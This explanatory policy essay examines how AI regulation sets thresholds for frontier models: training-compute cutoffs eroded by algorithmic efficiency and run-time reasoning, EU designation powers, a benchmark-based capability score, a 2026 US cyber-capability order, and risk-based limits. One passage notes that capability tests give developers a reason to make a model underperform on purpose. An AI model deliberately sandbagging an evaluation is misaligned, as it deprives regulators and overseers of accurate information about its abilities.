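
Suppose that every year, better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so training an equally capable model three years later would take about 2.6 × 10^24. The later model would be far below the EU threshold, although it could do just as much harm.

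Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered, but Heim and Koessler give two reasons a regulator might not lower it as fast as efficiency improves. Society may get better at defending itself, which would make a given capability less dangerous. A lower threshold would also cover smaller companies and universities, which would find the duties harder to bear.

The AI Act tells the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the inclusion of hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper and faster chips let more developers reach 10^25, but they do not make a model trained with that amount of compute more capable.

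Researchers sometimes correct for algorithmic progress by using "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3's figure would be much higher than 3.3 × 10^24. But regulators would first have to agree on how to measure performance, and could apply the measure confidently only to a finished model. Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation for now.

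#### Reasoning at run time

Compute also improves a model's answers after training. R1, which also uses 37 billion parameters at a time, needs about 7.4 × 10^14 operations to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. This reasoning may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but it adds nothing to the model's training compute.

Users can get similar gains by generating several answers and choosing the best, or by giving the model long documents to consult. Hooker worried that someone could supply sensitive biological data this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists run-time compute among the things thresholds fail to capture.

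Heim and Koessler thought it unlikely that improvements after pre-training would let a model catch up with others trained with hundreds of times as much compute. But much smaller gains can matter for the EU threshold. With the 5- to 20-fold gains in their estimates, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unimproved one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap between the two models would remain, because the larger one can use many of the same techniques, but a model below the threshold can still acquire abilities that lawmakers associated with models above it.

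### Designation as a remedy

The AI Act can cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 because the Commission has the power to designate models below the threshold. The US order had no such procedure for individual models, and the Secretary of Commerce would have had to change the technical conditions for everyone.

Designation is slower than the compute-based presumption because the Commission must learn about the model and gather the evidence itself, often only after release. The Commission can designate a model whose impact is "equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, but Heim and Koessler found this standard unclear.

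The power works best if capable models below the threshold are rare. If they became common, the Commission would have to assess them one by one, and the threshold would no longer save it much work.

### Thresholds based on tested capability

#### The EU proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes how the EU could test capabilities directly. It suggests six public benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro for general knowledge and reasoning, GPQA-diamond for science, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval for short programming tasks. The other two test how well models carry out longer tasks in software and machine learning.

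Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The method therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The study gives an example with four benchmarks and more than 30 models, in which each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the hardest level of MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results minus 5.25. The threshold is the score of a reference model, which is 0.99 for GPT-4o, the model the study used as an illustration.

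To limit the cost, testing would end early for weak models, such as those that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

DeepSeek-V3 would probably have exceeded the illustrative threshold. DeepSeek reported 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and 59.1% on GPQA-diamond, which contribute 3.9 points. The model would have needed only about 55% on each of the other two benchmarks, and it scored much higher than that on similar tests. The test conditions may have differed from those in the study, but the margin is large. A capability threshold could include a model that falls below the compute threshold.

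The benchmark threshold proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues is also open to the criticism that it is calibrated to existing models, because it is set at the score of one. They recommend updating it every six months so that it continues to separate the most advanced models from the rest. They also chose benchmarks that measure general ability rather than particular dangers. A model that can answer difficult physics questions is more likely to be dangerous than one that cannot, but its score does not show whether it can help someone carry out an attack.

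The study leaves the choice of reference model to the authorities, who could base it on evidence of risk, for instance by choosing the first model known to give substantial help with cyberattacks. But a threshold based on that danger should stay fixed when better models appear, while the AI Act's definition requires a comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

Capability tests also have practical drawbacks. They need a trained model, and they give a developer a reason to make its model do badly on purpose. But Hobbhahn and colleagues expect low scores to hurt a developer's reputation, and they would let the regulator's own results prevail if these were substantially better. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the more basic problem that tests cannot reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought to test for, and it therefore favours compute as the primary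 threshold.

#### The US order of June 2026

The United States has since moved towards testing for one particular danger, with Trump's June 2026 order on models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the definition does not use training compute.

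Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

Officials could base a threshold on evidence of danger rather than on the size of existing models. They could work out how skilled a model must be before it lets attackers break into systems they could not otherwise enter, and set the threshold there. They would keep it at that level whether all existing models reached it or none did.

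Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies did this. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Hooker's complaint about unexplained numbers applies even more strongly here, because the 10^26 threshold was at least public.

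Existing models also prompted this order. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes it as a response to concerns about two models then in limited testing, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber. If the agencies set the threshold just low enough to include those two, they again based it on existing models. This would still differ from 2023 in an important way, because the threshold would reflect what the models could do rather than how much compute they had used.

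The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but not with hacking would not qualify. The framework also relies on cooperation before release and does not restrict open models already available, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore remain in use however well it did on the test.

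#### Thresholds based on risk

A government could set a threshold without reference to existing models by stating it as an amount of risk, such as a maximum acceptable probability that a model causes a disaster of a given size. Heim and Koessler consider this the most direct approach but think estimates of such risks are still too unreliable to determine what a developer must do. Aviation regulators can quantify risk from historical data and known ways aircraft fail, but there is little historical data for advanced AI and a very large number of ways it could go wrong.
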